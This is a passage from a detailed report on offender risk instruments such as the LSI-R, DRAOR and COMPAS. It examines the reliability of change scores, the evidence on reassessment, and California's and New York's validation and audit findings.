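*Strategies for improving offender risk prediction* (Labrecque and Smith, 2015) cites the 2013 and 2014 studies as evidence that change in score improves on the accuracy of either score alone. Results from another group of parolees suggest otherwise. In one Midwestern state, 226 people paroled in 2010 had four LSI-R scores on file and another 356 had three. Among those with four scores, the last score explained about 25% of the variation in who was arrested or returned to prison within two years, by a standard approximate measure, and adding the first score to the model left the figure at 25%. Among those with three scores, the figure was 15% for both models. The first score added nothing in either group, as happens when b and c are equal.

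The researchers who analysed those parolees preferred to group people by how their scores changed over time. Among those with four scores, 126 people had scores that stayed high, and 61% of them reoffended. Another 58 had scores that started high and fell, and 31% of them reoffended. These paths explained 34% of the variation, compared with 25% for the last score. But the model that formed the groups also seems to have included reoffending as one of its variables, which would help to explain why none of the 42 people in the third group, whose scores were steadily low, reoffended. An instrument with an AUC of about 0.65 doesn't normally identify a group with no reoffenders when 41% of parolees reoffend. Testing the groups on new people would show whether the paths predict reoffending better than the last score.

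Labrecque and Smith summarise an argument by Christopher Baird, a critic of long risk/needs instruments, that dynamic items may add noise and lower accuracy because raters disagree more about friends or use of leisure time than about convictions. This objection matters more for change scores than for totals, because any fall in an LSI-R total has to come from the dynamic items, which staff find hardest to score. But among Labrecque and Smith's own sample of 1,549 probationers, scoring only criminal history did not predict significantly better than the full LSI-R total, and neither did keeping only the most predictive items.

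### How much of a change score is error

Subtracting one score from another removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the errors from both interviews. If both scores have the same spread and the same reliability r, and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1 − r₁₂, where r₁₂ is the correlation between the scores. The part due to error is proportional to 1 − r. The reliability of the change score is the share that remains:

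r(D) = 1 − (1 − r) / (1 − r₁₂) = (r − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂)

If each score has a reliability of 0.90 and the two correlate at 0.75, the reliability of the change score, r(D), is 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.60. So even though both scores are reliable, 40% of the variance in the change score is error. The table shows how quickly r(D) falls from there.

| Reliability of each score | Change score, if the two scores correlate at 0.60 | Change score, if they correlate at 0.75 |
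|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | Not possible |

The last cell is empty because two scores can't correlate more strongly than their reliability allows if their errors are unrelated. Successive LSI-R scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.63 among the Midwestern parolees, and most reliability estimates for risk instruments fall between 0.70 and 0.90. The parolees' change scores could therefore have been fairly reliable or mostly noise, depending on how carefully staff scored the forms.

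Suppose LSI-R totals have a standard deviation of eight points and a reliability of 0.90. If a person hasn't changed, the difference between their two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so an officer would need to see a change of about seven points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. At a reliability of 0.80, the change would need to be about ten points. The four-point drop behind Iowa's 6% figure is too small to interpret for any one person, though an average over hundreds of people can be informative.

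If a programme lowered everyone's score by exactly five points, the two scores would still correlate as highly as their reliability allows, and r(D) would be zero, because the change would not distinguish one person from another. Low reliability therefore means that change scores are poor at identifying who improved, even though people may have improved.

### Why a lower score may not be the cause

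Besides blurring the results, scoring error can create a link between falling scores and less reoffending when nobody has changed. Suppose two men both score 35 at their first interview. The first man's score is correct, but the second man should have had 30, and a strict interviewer scored him five points too high. At the second interview they score 35 and 30. Over the next two years the second man is less likely to reoffend, so the drop in his score seems to have predicted the outcome, although it only corrected the earlier mistake.

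This is regression to the mean. Extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones, because they are more likely to include errors that pushed them away from the average. If the average is 25 and reliability is 0.80, people who score 41 will average about 38 the next time without any real improvement. That accounts for most of a 10% drop. Agencies direct treatment to their highest scorers, so those people will usually appear to improve even if the treatment has no effect. Lee, Babchishin and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, point out that it is difficult to tell true change from this kind of error with only two scores.

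Changes in scoring staff cause similar trouble. Lowenkamp and Bechtel cite research in which LSI-R scores correlated with recidivism at 0.21 when trained staff did the scoring, 0.08 when untrained staff did it, and 0.25 in an agency that had used the instrument for at least three years. If an agency trains its staff between two rounds of interviews, the second round will predict better even if nothing in the clients' lives has changed. Scores can also drift. Irish probation officers gave higher LSI-R scores in 2006 than in 2005, which analysts attributed to officers' growing confidence with the form. A prison that wants to show progress before a parole hearing also has a reason to give lower scores.

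Even when a person really improves, the reasons may be unrelated to the agency, such as getting older and finding steady work. If their officer then relaxes supervision because the score has fallen, the officer will notice fewer breaches of conditions. Any recidivism measure that includes technical violations will therefore exaggerate how well the lower score predicts recidivism.

Howard and Dixon (2013), in *Identifying change in the likelihood of violent recidivism*, set out a widely used definition of a "causal dynamic risk factor". The factor must be correlated with reoffending, come before it, be capable of changing and, when it changes, be followed by a change in the probability of reoffending. This standard is useful for prediction, but a score that falls only because someone gets older and settles down could meet it, so "causal" here means less than it does in a drug trial.

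A randomised trial could show that a programme both lowers scores and prevents crime. It still wouldn't prove that one effect caused the other, because the treated people whose scores fell most would not be a random selection. Trials of many different programmes would be more convincing if the programmes that lowered average scores most also prevented the most reoffending.

### People who reoffend before the second interview

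The 2,849 Iowans all had at least two scores, so the sample excluded anyone who left supervision or went back to prison before a second interview. That could be a large group. In Lowenkamp and Bechtel's Iowa sample, people who were rearrested were arrested on average 335 days after supervision began. A study that waited a year for the second score would miss many, perhaps most, of the reoffenders, because their arrests would come before it started counting.

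Losing the people who fail quickly makes the reassessed group look safer and can make the second score look less accurate. The remaining people are more alike and therefore harder to rank, so the second score's AUC may be lower than the first score's AUC on the full group. Comparing both scores only on the remaining people avoids this problem but leaves out the quick failures, whom agencies most want to identify.

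Counting offences from the first score instead of the second creates a worse error. An arrest between the two interviews raises the second score, because it adds points to the criminal history section and may cause the person to lose a job. Agencies also schedule extra assessments after events like this. A researcher who counted the arrest as an outcome would find that rising scores "predict" reoffending that had already happened.

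### What a second score could add at best

Suppose a fresh LSI-R score has an AUC of 0.65 and a reliability of 0.90, and correlates at 0.75 with a score taken a year earlier. Suppose too that only a person's current situation affects reoffending, the most favourable assumption for reassessment. The old score would then have an AUC of about 0.63, or about 0.60 if the two scores correlated at only 0.60.

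Reassessment could therefore improve prediction by about 0.02 to 0.05. In a group of 1,000 people, 300 of whom reoffend, that would identify about 11 to 22 more reoffenders if a quarter of those who do not reoffend were wrongly flagged. Most studies so far would probably have missed a real gain of 0.02, so a study that found no improvement may have been too small to detect one. A gain much larger than 0.05 deserves suspicion.

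### Young people in Vancouver

In *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?* (2017), Viljoen, Gray and colleagues ran a carefully designed test using the YLS/CMI, the youth version of the Level of Service inventory. They distinguished three reasons why a newer score might predict better. Old scores might become outdated, tracking changes in the person might help, or assessors might get to know the person. Each explanation implies a different pattern. If scores become outdated, one assessment will predict the next three months better than the next two years. If getting to know the person helps, later assessments will be more accurate than early ones even with the same length of follow-up.

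Research assistants used interviews and files to assess 156 young people on probation with the YLS/CMI, then repeated the assessment every three months for a year, completing 624 assessments in all. The first score's accuracy barely declined over time, with an AUC for any new charge of 0.73 at three and six months, 0.72 at a year and 0.71 at two years. Later assessments were no more accurate than the first, whether the same assistant or a different one carried them out. Young people with higher average scores offended more, but a young person's offending didn't change in step with their score when it rose above or fell below their own average.

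The last finding rests on the young people's own reports of offending, because there were too few charges for that analysis. With 156 participants, the study could also have been too small to detect a gain of the size estimated above. The average of each person's YLS/CMI scores had an AUC of 0.76 for any charge, compared with 0.73 for the initial score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But accuracy did not decline over two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a Level of Service score becomes outdated within months.

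### Larger studies of other instruments

Howard and Dixon had far more data, covering 196,493 people in England and Wales whom probation and prison staff had scored repeatedly on an instrument called OASys. They tested its violence scale, which has seven items meant to be dynamic. The current score predicted violent reoffending better than the initial one, and both the initial score and the change since then were significant predictors. By the algebra above, newer scores therefore added information. Five of the seven items changed in only 6% to 15% of successive assessments, and the other two seldom changed at all. For some people, no item changed over a long series of assessments, which suggests that staff were sometimes copying the previous form.

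Howard worked for the agency that ran OASys, so this is a developer's result, but the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Howard and Dixon also describe smaller studies with similar results. In one, Brown and colleagues scored 136 Canadian prisoners before release and again one and three months afterwards, and the updated scores predicted better than those from before release. A follow-up by Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings by graduate researchers and by serving parole officers.

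In their study for the Canadian government, Lee and colleagues examined how quickly scores lose accuracy. They used two instruments for men convicted of sexual offences. The ACUTE-2007 has seven items about things that can change within days, such as access to victims, and takes five to ten minutes. The STABLE-2007 has 13 items about things that change more slowly, such as impulsivity, and requires an interview of 90 minutes or more. The larger of their two samples was 4,221 men under supervision in British Columbia. The table shows how well these men's initial and most recent scores predicted any recidivism, including technical violations. The measure is Harrell's C, which can be read like an AUC but also accounts for how soon people reoffend.

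| Recidivism counted | ACUTE, initial | ACUTE, most recent | STABLE, initial | STABLE, most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days of the last assessment | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| Within 180 days of the last assessment | 0.678 | 0.708 | 0.693 | 0.696 |

Updating the short checklist improved accuracy by 0.02 to 0.03, while updating the long one improved it by 0.003 at most. Lee and colleagues report strong statistical evidence that the updated STABLE scores fitted the data better, but in a sample this large even a tiny improvement can be significant. Half of the men had two STABLE assessments or fewer, so for many the initial score was also the most recent. This makes the gain look smaller than it would if everyone had been reassessed often.

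Lee and colleagues also take the fall in the STABLE's accuracy from 0.746 to 0.696 as evidence that its scores become less accurate over six months. But accuracy falls by almost the same amount for the initial scores, so at least part of the fall may come from which offences the two rows include, not the age of the scores. The LSI-R, with its long interview and many questions about work, family and past behaviour, is much more like the STABLE than the ACUTE.

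### The DRAOR in New Zealand and Iowa

The Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry (DRAOR) is a 19-item checklist that probation and parole officers update as they supervise someone. It covers problems that change slowly, such as attitudes; problems that change quickly, such as anger or job loss; and strengths that may protect against reoffending.

Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism*, analysed 68,667 DRAOR assessments of 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand, about 20 each. Reassessments predicted recidivism better than the initial score, and the most recent assessment fitted the data better than the average of the earlier ones. The second result is the best evidence in this research that risk itself changes, because if scores varied from week to week only through error, an average of many would predict better than any single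 one. However, officers scored people roughly weekly, and the forecasts covered only the next week or two. An officer who learns that a parolee has lost his job and started drinking can reasonably expect trouble within days, but this is weak evidence about an inventory repeated once a year.

A later analysis of the same parolees compared several ways of summarising a person's scores. The total change since the first assessment predicted worst, and the current score together with recent change predicted better. MHS sells comparative reports for the LSI-R that encourage staff to look at the total change.

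Results were different for the DRAOR, which Iowa adopted in 2014. Researchers followed about 11,400 adults under community supervision between 2018 and 2020. For returns to custody of any kind, including for breaches of supervision conditions, the initial scores had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 and the most recent scores had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69, a difference within the margin of error. For new crimes alone, the initial scores had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.61, and the most recent scores were not predictive. But only 28 people counted as reoffenders in the new-crime comparison, so it is nearly worthless as a test.

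The scores had hardly changed. Among 4,736 people with at least three assessments, differences between clients accounted for 84% of the variance in the slow-moving items, leaving little for change over time. The most likely reason is that the software filled in each new form with the previous answers. Some officers also skipped reassessments that policy required, so the old answers counted as the new score. The New Zealand and Iowa studies disagree because officers used the DRAOR differently. Ralph Serin, who developed the DRAOR, worked on both studies, so his allegiance to it can't explain the disagreement.

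This matters for the LS/CMI and COMPAS, whose software also offers to carry old answers forward. Copied answers raise the correlation between two scores without making either more accurate. An agency that looked only at the correlation would conclude that its clients had changed little and that its staff scored consistently.

In Coulter and Lloyd's 2024 Australian comparison, the DRAOR improved on the LS/RNR's forecasts of short-term recidivism, which fits the New Zealand results. This doesn't show that the DRAOR would also do better over two years, or that repeating the LS/RNR more often would make its forecasts as good.

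### How often to score people again

No LSI-R study has compared intervals between assessments, so any recommended interval is inferred from other instruments. The evidence for frequent reassessment is strongest for short checklists of fast-changing circumstances. Lee and colleagues recommend updating the ACUTE at every meeting or at least every 30 days, and the New Zealand results support doing the same with the DRAOR.

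The case for frequent rescoring is much weaker for long inventories. Lee and colleagues favour rescoring the STABLE every six months over every 12, but their comparisons stopped at 180 days, so they were extrapolating to the longer interval. In Vancouver, the YLS/CMI was as accurate after two years as after three months. Some LSI-R items cover a whole year, such as the one about three or more changes of address, so a person who settles down cannot lower their score on them within six months.

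On this evidence, a full LSI-R about once a year is enough, with a short checklist in between and an extra LSI-R after a major event such as a relapse or losing a home. A shorter cycle is also hard to keep up, as New Jersey found with its six-month rule for parolees.

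## California: COMPAS scores for prisoners and parolees

California's prison system began scoring people with COMPAS in 2006 and stopped relying on it to predict reoffending less than three years later. It still uses the needs scales. Researchers have tested the risk scales on tens of thousands of people there, and the state auditor has examined how staff used the scores.

### What the department bought

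The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation acquired COMPAS in 2005 after examining four vendors in depth. According to the California State Auditor's *Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2011), the department listed prediction among its criteria, along with cost, training and the ability to reassess people. It chose Northpointe's COMPAS because the tool came closest to the department's existing rules and was easy to use.

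The department originally used COMPAS to prepare people for release. In May 2007 a new law required it to assess all prisoners and place them in programmes likely to reduce reoffending, and the department began using COMPAS earlier in prisoners' sentences as well.

| Point in the sentence | Start | Form now or later used | Questions for men / women | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 240 days of parole | March 2006 | Reentry | 45 / 126 | Case plan for life outside |
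| Reception centre | June 2007 | Core | 93 / 188 | Choice of prison and programmes |
| Prison | March 2011 | Core, if not already done | 93 / 188 | Choice of programmes |

A person could therefore be assessed with COMPAS twice while serving one sentence, but the difference between the two scores would not be a usable measure of change, because Core covers the person's past life and Reentry covers their upcoming release.

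### The 2007 review and the state's own risk tool

The department commissioned Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden, of the University of California, Irvine, to review the evidence for COMPAS. When they reported in December 2007, staff had been scoring people for 21 months.

Skeem and Eno Louden looked for evidence that different staff would give the same person the same score, that the needs scales measured the problems they were named after, and that the scores predicted recidivism among people like California's prisoners. They found no sound evidence for any of these, though they did find that COMPAS was fairly easy to use and that the items within most scales correlated with one another.

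The gaps were missing studies, not bad results, and Northpointe could later fill some of them. All seven follow-up studies in its 2012 guide date from 2008 or later, so none was available to the reviewers. For the needs scales, Northpointe cites correlations with LSI-R scales found in California. On agreement between staff, it relies mostly on its argument about fixed-choice answers. Testing that argument would require having two people score the same prisoner.

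The department developed the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) instead of validating Northpointe's risk scales, which nobody had tested on Californians. It began using the CSRA in February 2009. Like Washington's records-only instrument, the CSRA needs no interview. It uses age, sex, past convictions and violations of supervision to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested for a felony within three years of release. In January 2010 Northpointe agreed to build the CSRA into the COMPAS software, so a prisoner's COMPAS file could contain a risk score that Northpointe had not designed.

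### The 2010 validation

Farabee, Zhang, Roberts and Yang reported their validation of COMPAS in 2010, more than a year after the department had switched to the CSRA. They followed 25,009 people after release from prison. The general recidivism scale had an AUC of 0.70 for predicting any arrest, and the violence scale had an AUC of 0.65 for predicting arrest for a violent offense. The state paid the University of California $480,000 for a COMPAS validation study, presumably this one.

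The figure for violence is the more damaging, because Northpointe's violence scale clearly outperformed the LSI-R in the company's own New York figures. In California, where outsiders did the testing, the scale did about as well as the LSI-R total had done for violent felonies in Washington. Northpointe's study of people leaving prison in Michigan also found slightly higher AUCs than the Californian study. This is consistent with an allegiance effect, though the Michigan study counted convictions and the two states police and prosecute differently.

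California's high rate of return to prison also affected what an AUC of 0.70 meant there. Among felons released in 2005–06, 67.5% returned within three years, for new crimes or parole violations. Suppose a tool with an AUC of 0.70 for that outcome scores 1,000 such people, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, with a cut-off that wrongly flags a quarter of those who stay out.

| | Return to prison | Stay out | Share who return |
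|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 356 | 81 | 81% |
| Not flagged | 319 | 244 | 57% |

Four out of five flagged people return, but so do most unflagged people. A parole agent who treated unflagged people as safe would usually be wrong.

The validation also produced the test-retest averages that Northpointe cites, 0.88 for COMPAS and 0.64 for the LSI-R. Part of COMPAS's advantage comes from its multiple-choice format, since a person can repeat an answer whether or not it is true. The California State Auditor noted that staff mostly could not verify what prisoners told them.

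The low reliability of the LSI-R scales limits how strongly they can correlate with the matching COMPAS scales. The observed correlations ran from 0.48 to 0.64. Two imperfect measures of the same thing can correlate at no more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With average reliabilities of 0.88 for COMPAS and 0.64 for the LSI-R, that limit is 0.75. Dividing the observed correlations by 0.75 gives 0.64 to 0.85. The scales that agree best may therefore measure nearly the same problem, with more random error in the LSI-R version. At the lower end, a good deal of disagreement remains that random error can't explain. The correction is rough for any single scale because it uses average reliabilities.

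### Four facts from the record

In *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS*, Zhang, Roberts and Farabee (2014) followed 91,334 parolees, whom staff had assessed before release, for up to two years. The AUC was again 0.70 for any rearrest and again lower for violent offences. The 91,334 probably include the 25,009 people in the 2010 report, so the two publications are probably not independent tests.

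Zhang and colleagues then built a model from four facts already in official records: sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests. It predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS. They concluded that existing records might be a cheaper way to assess risk at release.

The result is plausible because the COMPAS risk scales rely heavily on age and criminal history, and the two predictors therefore share most of their useful information. The rest of COMPAS can improve the forecast only as far as it adds information missing from the record, and people with long records also tend to have drug problems, little work and friends who have been arrested.

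The size of the effect can be worked out. Let d be the distance between the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, in standard deviations. If the records score has distance d₁, a needs score has distance d₂, and the two correlate at ρ within each group, the best possible weighted combination has

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

A records score might have an AUC of 0.70 and a needs score an AUC of 0.62, the figure for the LSI-R's education and companions items in Washington.

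| Correlation between the two scores | AUC with the best weights | AUC with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

If the needs score and the record are unrelated, the interview adds 0.03. If their correlation is 0.4, it adds less than 0.005, and if the scoring rule gives the needs score too much weight, the combination predicts worse than the record alone. So a needs scale can be linked to reoffending without usefully improving the forecast.

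A model fitted to Californian parolees has an advantage over COMPAS because it is tuned to the people it is tested on, while Northpointe did not set the COMPAS weights on parolees. With four inputs and 91,334 people, there is almost no risk that such a model merely fits chance patterns, but it might do worse in another state or a decade later, as Washington's records-only tool did. A fairer comparison would refit both sets of inputs on half of the parolees and test them on the other half.

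In 2007–08 only 53% of the people released to parole had a COMPAS assessment from the previous 12 months, and the department's early rules excluded people in its enhanced psychiatric outpatient programme and those facing deportation. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how either method would perform for people outside the sample.

None of these results test how well COMPAS identifies people's needs. The four-factor model gives the same score to two people with the same age, sex and arrest record, though one may be addicted to heroin and the other unable to read. A scale that correctly distinguishes them is useful to staff who assign treatment places, even if it doesn't improve the AUC. Zhang and colleagues credit COMPAS with other attractive features, such as case management, but these need separate evidence, as Washington's interviews do.

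### What the auditor found

The California State Auditor reported in September 2011 that the benefits of COMPAS were uncertain at best. The audit covered the use and cost of COMPAS, not its accuracy, and most of its findings concern what happened to scores after staff produced them.

COMPAS scores had little effect on placement at the reception centres. Staff at eight of the 12 centres told the auditor that security level, medical needs, gang ties and free beds decided where a person went. A weekly bulletin listed which prisons had space and what staff should give priority, and in the week of 7 March 2011 a place in drug treatment ranked last of eight priorities. An official who made final placement decisions had received no training in COMPAS and said that staff across the prisons did not believe in it.

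As of February 2011, only 35,814 of 146,111 prisoners (24.5%) had been through a Core assessment. The department had suspended the assessments from August 2009 to March 2010 to move people through reception faster. The prisons had contracted programmes for only two of the five needs that COMPAS reported.

| Need | Assessed prisoners with a moderate or high need | Estimated prisoners with that need and suitable time left | Programme capacity per year |
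|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 71% | 17,495 | 7,886 |
| Academic/vocational | 55% | 16,574 | 43,601 |
| Anger and violence | 45% | not estimated | none |
| Criminal thinking | 43% | not estimated | none |
| Family criminality | 30% | not estimated | none |

The estimates assume that the assessed quarter resembled everyone else. Even so, there were far too few places for the largest need and more than enough for the next largest. The substance abuse scale was also a poor way to ration places, because a label that covers seven people in ten can't be used to decide which of them should go first.

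Drug treatment was the one programme in which COMPAS was supposed to influence admission. In February 2011, about 800 participants had a moderate or high need for treatment according to their COMPAS scores, 310 had a low need, and 740 had no assessment on file. Among participants with an assessment, 72% had a moderate or high need, compared with 71% of all assessed prisoners. Either the score had almost no influence on admissions, or staff were finding drug problems in people's files that COMPAS had missed, which the department said often happened.

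The auditor viewed the assessment before parole more favorably. It produced a case plan with goals and the addresses of local services, which prisoners could contact before release. But parolees did not have to follow the plan, and some parole agents ignored it. One agent in Stockton said he knew of free or cheaper services nearby, and a plan the auditor examined listed sober-living homes at $371 and $700 a month. A pilot that began in August 2010 required parolees to work on such goals as a condition of parole.

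The auditor could not establish what COMPAS had cost. The department had reported spending $14.6 million over two years but had no accounting records to support the total. The auditor could verify only $5.4 million, of which $4.9 million went to Northpointe. Staff time probably cost more than the software. More than 140 employees spent 72% of their time on the pre-parole assessments, which cost over $5.2 million a year. The department completed about 171,000 of these in five years, or roughly 34,000 a year, so each cost around $150 in salaries. Looking up four facts from a criminal record costs almost nothing, so the case plans have to justify nearly all of that money.

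### The department's answer

The auditor recommended that the department suspend COMPAS until it had issued regulations on its use and shown the legislature a plan for measuring its effect on recidivism. The department refused, saying that a suspension would waste five years of training and that scarce money made it more important to put people in the right programme. It also objected that an assessment can't change behaviour, so only treatment could be expected to reduce reoffending.

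That last point is correct, but it does not fully answer the request. The case for a needs score is that treatment works better when staff use the score to choose who gets it, and that can be tested. The auditor suggested comparing people who entered a programme because of COMPAS with people who entered for other reasons, but this comparison would be weak because the two groups would differ in many other ways. More people qualified for drug treatment than could have it, so the department could have run a better test by assigning places at random. It could then have checked whether treatment reduced rearrests more among people with high COMPAS needs scores than among people with low ones.

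By October 2014 the department had a regulation on COMPAS, in force since February 2013, but the California State Auditor's *Report 2010-124 Recommendations and Responses in 2014-041* still lists five of seven recommendations as not fully implemented. In its reply, the department reported a recidivism rate of 62.2% for people who had taken part in drug treatment in prison and 63.9% for people who had not, regardless of COMPAS need. It also reported lower rates for people with a drug need who had finished both the prison programme and aftercare. People who finish two programmes are usually more motivated and settled than those who drop out, so the lower rates may have little to do with treatment and nothing to do with the score. The department was still planning the comparison that mattered, between treated people with and without a COMPAS need.

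### What California uses now

California still divides the work as it did in 2009, with COMPAS as the needs tool and the CSRA as the primary predictor of risk, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), an annual list required by state law. CSRA scores run from 1 to 5. People who score 5 cannot join the community reentry programmes and receive "High Control" supervision on parole. The journalist Khari Johnson pointed out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the state had reported no high-risk systems a year earlier. The article mistakenly describes COMPAS as the source of recidivism scores.

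The corrections department says in the inventory that COMPAS, unlike a criminal record, can be updated, so a person's needs score falls as they complete training and their supervision can ease. This is unlikely to happen in prison because of the department's own rules. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Automated Needs Assessment Tool*, as it stood in September 2024, staff assess everyone at reception, but at annual reviews only those who have no completed assessment. A person who arrives with a high employment need and spends six years learning a trade can still have the old score on file afterward.

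The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation has proposed a way around this that doesn't require rescoring. Its *Notice of Change to Regulations* (2026) would count a medium or high employment need as met once a person finished a vocational programme, earned a college degree or gained one of several certificates. This would cost less than another interview and be harder to fake, but California would collect no second score that could be used to check Northpointe's claim that COMPAS measures changes in risk.

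Two other benefits listed in the inventory don't fit how the tools work. The department says that COMPAS can give early warning of a sudden job loss, but only a recent assessment could do that. It also calls the CSRA a "second opinion" on COMPAS, to check whether the two scores align. But COMPAS measures needs and the CSRA measures risk, so a 60-year-old with a drinking problem and one old conviction should score high on COMPAS and low on the CSRA.

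The California Department of Technology lists no accuracy figures for either tool. As research on COMPAS, the corrections department cites a general RAND report on risk and needs assessment, which does not compare COMPAS with the CSRA. The COMPAS entry mentions neither of the Californian validations. Parole staff use a different calculation when deciding whether to discharge someone. It combines the CSRA score with the person's current housing, employment, compliance with conditions and social ties, and recommends either discharge or continued parole.

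## New York: COMPAS at probation intake and before the parole board

New York helped design the version of COMPAS it bought. In 1999 the state's Division of Probation and Correctional Alternatives and county probation directors chose Northpointe to develop an instrument for New York, according to the Division's *Revised Guidance* (2008) for officers. Four counties piloted it. In 2005 the Division and Northpointe began to rebuild it, because probation staff wanted more emphasis on professional judgement and official records. The new version, COMPAS-Probation, came into use in December 2007, and by 2012 all 57 county probation departments outside New York City were using it. The state's prisons then adopted a different form, COMPAS Reentry, for people approaching parole.

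### Two tests on probationers

Northpointe's researchers published the first large test, *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009). The study covered 2,328 people whom staff had scored before sentencing or at the start of probation. It used a Cox model, which estimates how much each extra point on a scale multiplies a person's rate of arrest at any given time.

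Taken one at a time, most of the scales were significantly associated with new felony arrests. The AUCs of the risk models ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across subgroups and three outcomes, and most were above 0.70. Brennan and colleagues concluded that COMPAS was at least as good as other major instruments. The subgroups were small, so chance could explain much of the range in AUCs. For example, in a subgroup of 400 people, 60 of whom have a new arrest, an AUC has a margin of error of about 0.08, so a true value of 0.72 could easily be measured as 0.66 or 0.80.

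The state ran the second test. In *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, Lansing (2012) followed the 16,303 people in the DCJS probation sample for two years and counted any new felony or misdemeanour arrest. The general recidivism scale had an AUC of 0.71. Overall, 34.0% of people had a new arrest. The rate was 16.9% at the low risk level, 32.7% at medium and 53.8% at high.

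A little over half of the people with a new arrest had been rated high risk, and nearly one in five low risk. Lansing did not test the violence scale because Northpointe had changed it in July 2010, too recently to follow anyone up.

Northpointe had told agencies that the AUCs for its 2,328 cases were 0.68 to 0.71, so the state's result shows no sign of an allegiance effect. But the two studies probably tested different versions of the instrument, because the rebuilt one had been in use for barely a year when the 2009 article appeared.

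### How independent the state's study was

Lansing worked for DCJS, which had a stake in the result. Its probation office had developed the instrument with Northpointe, and Lansing thanks two Northpointe researchers for their support and comments, including Dieterich, who had co-written the 2009 study. According to its reply to a 2019 public records request, DCJS also decides which instruments qualify under a grant rule for probation departments. The study is therefore more independent than one by Northpointe, but less independent than the Washington and California tests. However, Lansing reported several errors that a vendor would have had little reason to look for.

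Two features of the method make the scale look better than the evidence warrants, and the first concerns calibration. Lansing reports that expected and actual rearrest rates matched closely in every decile, but the expected rates came from a regression fitted to the same 16,303 outcomes. The average rate from such a regression always equals the average in the data. The match shows that rearrest rates rose smoothly from decile to decile, but not that anyone could have forecast those rates in advance.

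The second concerns who was in the sample. Lansing started with 26,315 people and excluded the 6%, about 1,600, whose first new arrest came before their COMPAS assessment. That was correct, but it removed many of the quickest reoffenders, as in the Iowa reassessment studies. Including them would have raised the share with a new arrest from 34% to about 40%.

Lansing found that officers overrode the recommended supervision level in only 1% of cases, while Northpointe expects overrides in 8% to 15%. The officers may have agreed with the scores or stopped questioning them.

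### Errors by offence and age

Lansing also ran a more demanding test, comparing the overall expected rates with actual rates in particular groups. About 28% of the sample were on probation for Vehicle and Traffic Law offences, mostly drunk driving. The rest had Penal Law convictions for offences such as theft, assault and drug dealing.

| Decile | Everyone | Penal Law cases | Traffic-law cases |
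|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 19.9% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 25.2% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 29.4% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 33.1% | 37.8% | 17.4% |
| 7 | 36.4% | 40.9% | 18.7% |
| 8 | 42.6% | 45.8% | 26.3% |
| 9 | 52.6% | 54.0% | 43.2% |
| 10 | 64.1% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

A drunk driver in decile 7, near the top of the medium range, was less likely to be arrested again than a Penal Law offender in decile 2. In most deciles the scale overstated the risk of traffic-law offenders by more than 10 percentage points.

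The AUC was 0.68 within each of the two groups. The overall AUC of 0.71 is higher because it also includes pairs with one person from each group. These pairs are easier to rank because Penal Law offenders had both higher scores and more arrests. A department that supervises mostly one kind of offender should expect an AUC of 0.68.

The state had warned officers in 2008 that COMPAS alone did not reliably predict risk for several groups, including drunk drivers and people with mental illness. Lansing recommends adding a specialised test for drunk driving. That would help only a little, because a quarter of the traffic-law group's first new arrests were for alcohol-related driving. Lansing also suggests adding the type of conviction to the equation, which would correct the error more directly. One likely cause of the error is that the substance abuse scale, which feeds into the recidivism score,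 counts drunk-driving arrests.

The scale understated the chance of a new arrest by 6 to 10 percentage points for people aged 16 to 18 and overstated it by up to 12 points for people aged 44 and older. Its forecasts were about right for the ages in between. Lansing suggests that these errors arose because teenagers have had little time to build up a record, courts seal many juvenile cases, and old convictions become less predictive as people age. The data that Northpointe used to set the weights also included few of the youngest and oldest offenders.

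Lansing argues that these errors should not reduce confidence in the scale, because its forecasts still fell with age, as actual arrests did. This argument supports the scale's ranking of people by risk, but not its risk labels. A 12-point error covers most of the 16-point gap between the low and medium levels, and a 50-year-old with the wrong label may face closer supervision than the risk warrants. Lansing promised to correct the equation for age and to do further work on the traffic-law cases. The study did not compare accuracy across racial groups, although the questionnaire records race.

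### Six inputs, two of which drift

Lansing lists the inputs of the New York recidivism scale, though not their weights:

- criminal involvement, a scale based mainly on numbers of arrests and convictions
- educational and vocational problems
- substance abuse problems
- age at first arrest
- age at the time of the assessment
- arrest rate, which is the number of prior arrests divided by the years since the first one

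The equation's inputs don't match what officers were told. A guide to the scales, which Northpointe wrote and Lansing reprints as an appendix, lists criminal associates and early delinquency among the main factors in the recidivism score. Neither is a separate input to the New York equation. The history of noncompliance scale isn't an input either, although it tied for the strongest link with new arrests among the 19 risk and need scales. Half of the people at its high level had a new arrest, compared with a quarter of those at its low level. The substance abuse scale is an input, but the difference between its high and low levels was only seven percentage points. Northpointe may have had good reason to leave out noncompliance, which overlaps with the arrest counts, but the choice of inputs should have been tested separately.

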